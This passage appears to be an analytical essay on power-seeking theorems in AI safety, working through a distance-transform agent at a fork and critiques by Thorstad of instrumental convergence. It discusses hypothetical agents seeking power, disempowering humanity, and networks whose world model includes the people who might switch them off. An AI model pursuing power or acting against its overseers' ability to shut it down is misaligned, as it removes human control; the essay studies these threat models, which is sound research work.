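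To state the general result, let $f(X\mid\theta)$ be the probability of choosing an outcome in $X$. The orbit of $\theta$ consists of all the versions of it that we get by swapping outcomes. Suppose that $n$ different permutations turn every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$, and that all the resulting settings are distinct. Then in every orbit,

$$\#\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta': f(A\mid\theta')>f(B\mid\theta')\}.$$

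The proof is a count: each setting that favours $A$ has $n$ partners that favour $B$, and no two settings share a partner.

A distance transform fits the theorem. Suppose an agent stands at a fork, with one possible goal cell on the left and five on the right, and a programmer marks one of the six as the goal. The agent goes left for one goal and right for the other five. Swapping the left-hand cell with each right-hand cell gives five permutations, so $n=5$.

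Turner and Tadepalli say that a policy seeks power if it moves to states from which an agent could do well on average across many reward functions. The agent tends to keep its options open in this sense. If it cannot turn back after the fork, it can reach five of the six goals from the right-hand side but only one from the left.

The agent tends to go right because five of the six goals are on the right, not because it is trying to keep its options open. It never counts the goals on each side, and when the mark is on the left, it goes left every time and gives up the other five.

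The theorem also doesn't depend on search. Turner and Tadepalli include a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses $A$ if it is 1 and $B$ otherwise. This rule makes the same choices as the agent at the fork, with no map or distances. Their definition also covers a rule that ignores its parameter and picks an outcome at random. Their sense of "retargetable" is therefore much broader than Wentworth's, and the tendency cannot show that a system contains an optimizer.

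The result can change if the goal is a set of cells. Suppose that the left-hand cell is closer to the fork than any of the others, so that the agent goes left whenever that cell is in the marked set:

| Cells marked | Sets that send it left | Sets that send it right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

Over all 63 sets, the agent goes left 32 times and right 31 times. The theorem is still true, but its condition no longer holds. With four cells marked, for instance, the agent goes left for ten sets and right for only five, so the left sets don't have enough partners. If the left-hand cell were the farthest, the agent would go left for only one of the 63 sets. So "five of six" depends on which goals we count and where they are.

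Turner and Tadepalli are mainly concerned with changing the reward during training, not an input to a finished program. They expect better training algorithms to be more retargetable because those algorithms explore more. An older algorithm, DQN, can't learn to leave the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change of reward will send its agent elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli then speculate that capable agents will have internal goals, that different rewards will produce different goals, and that most of these goals will lead the agents to seek power over the world. The fork supports none of these claims. They also acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build such agents, and that the results are not a concern for an AI aligned with human interests.

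The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) that these theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the system. At the fork, the agent goes right for five of the six possible goals, but the probability that it goes right depends on which goals the designers choose. If they always mark the left-hand cell, the agent always goes left.

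In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would help with many goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he has other values.

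At the fork, being on the right helps with five of the six goals, which is a small case of Goal Realization. The agent goes right for those five, but it does so to reach the marked cell, not to keep its options open. The example doesn't bear on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agent takes nothing from anyone by choosing a corridor. Thorstad is right that this stronger claim needs its own argument.

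His case for optimism is weaker. He told GPT-4o to suppose its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows the model can recognize a terrible plan when a user describes one, but it is poor evidence of what an agent would do while pursuing a goal of its own.

### A harmless part of a larger system

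By itself, a distance transform on an ordinary map has only one of the four properties, competence in unfamiliar situations, and only for new maps. Its goal comes from outside, it sets no subgoals, and its map doesn't include training or oversight. Finding one inside a network would therefore be no reason for alarm, since even a delivery robot needs something like it to get down a corridor.

But other parts of the same network could supply the missing properties. One part could choose goals that differ from the training objective, another could divide them into subgoals, and a broad world model could include the people who might switch the system off. Whenever the network needed a route or a sequence of actions, it could turn the problem into a graph and run the distance transform on it. The transform itself would be no more dangerous, but it would make the rest of the system more effective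 at pursuing whatever goals it had.

Finding a harmless routine in one part of a network doesn't show that the whole network is safe. Researchers who find a distance transform should trace its inputs to learn which part of the network marks the goal, and whether the graph represents only the building or also the people in charge of the robot.
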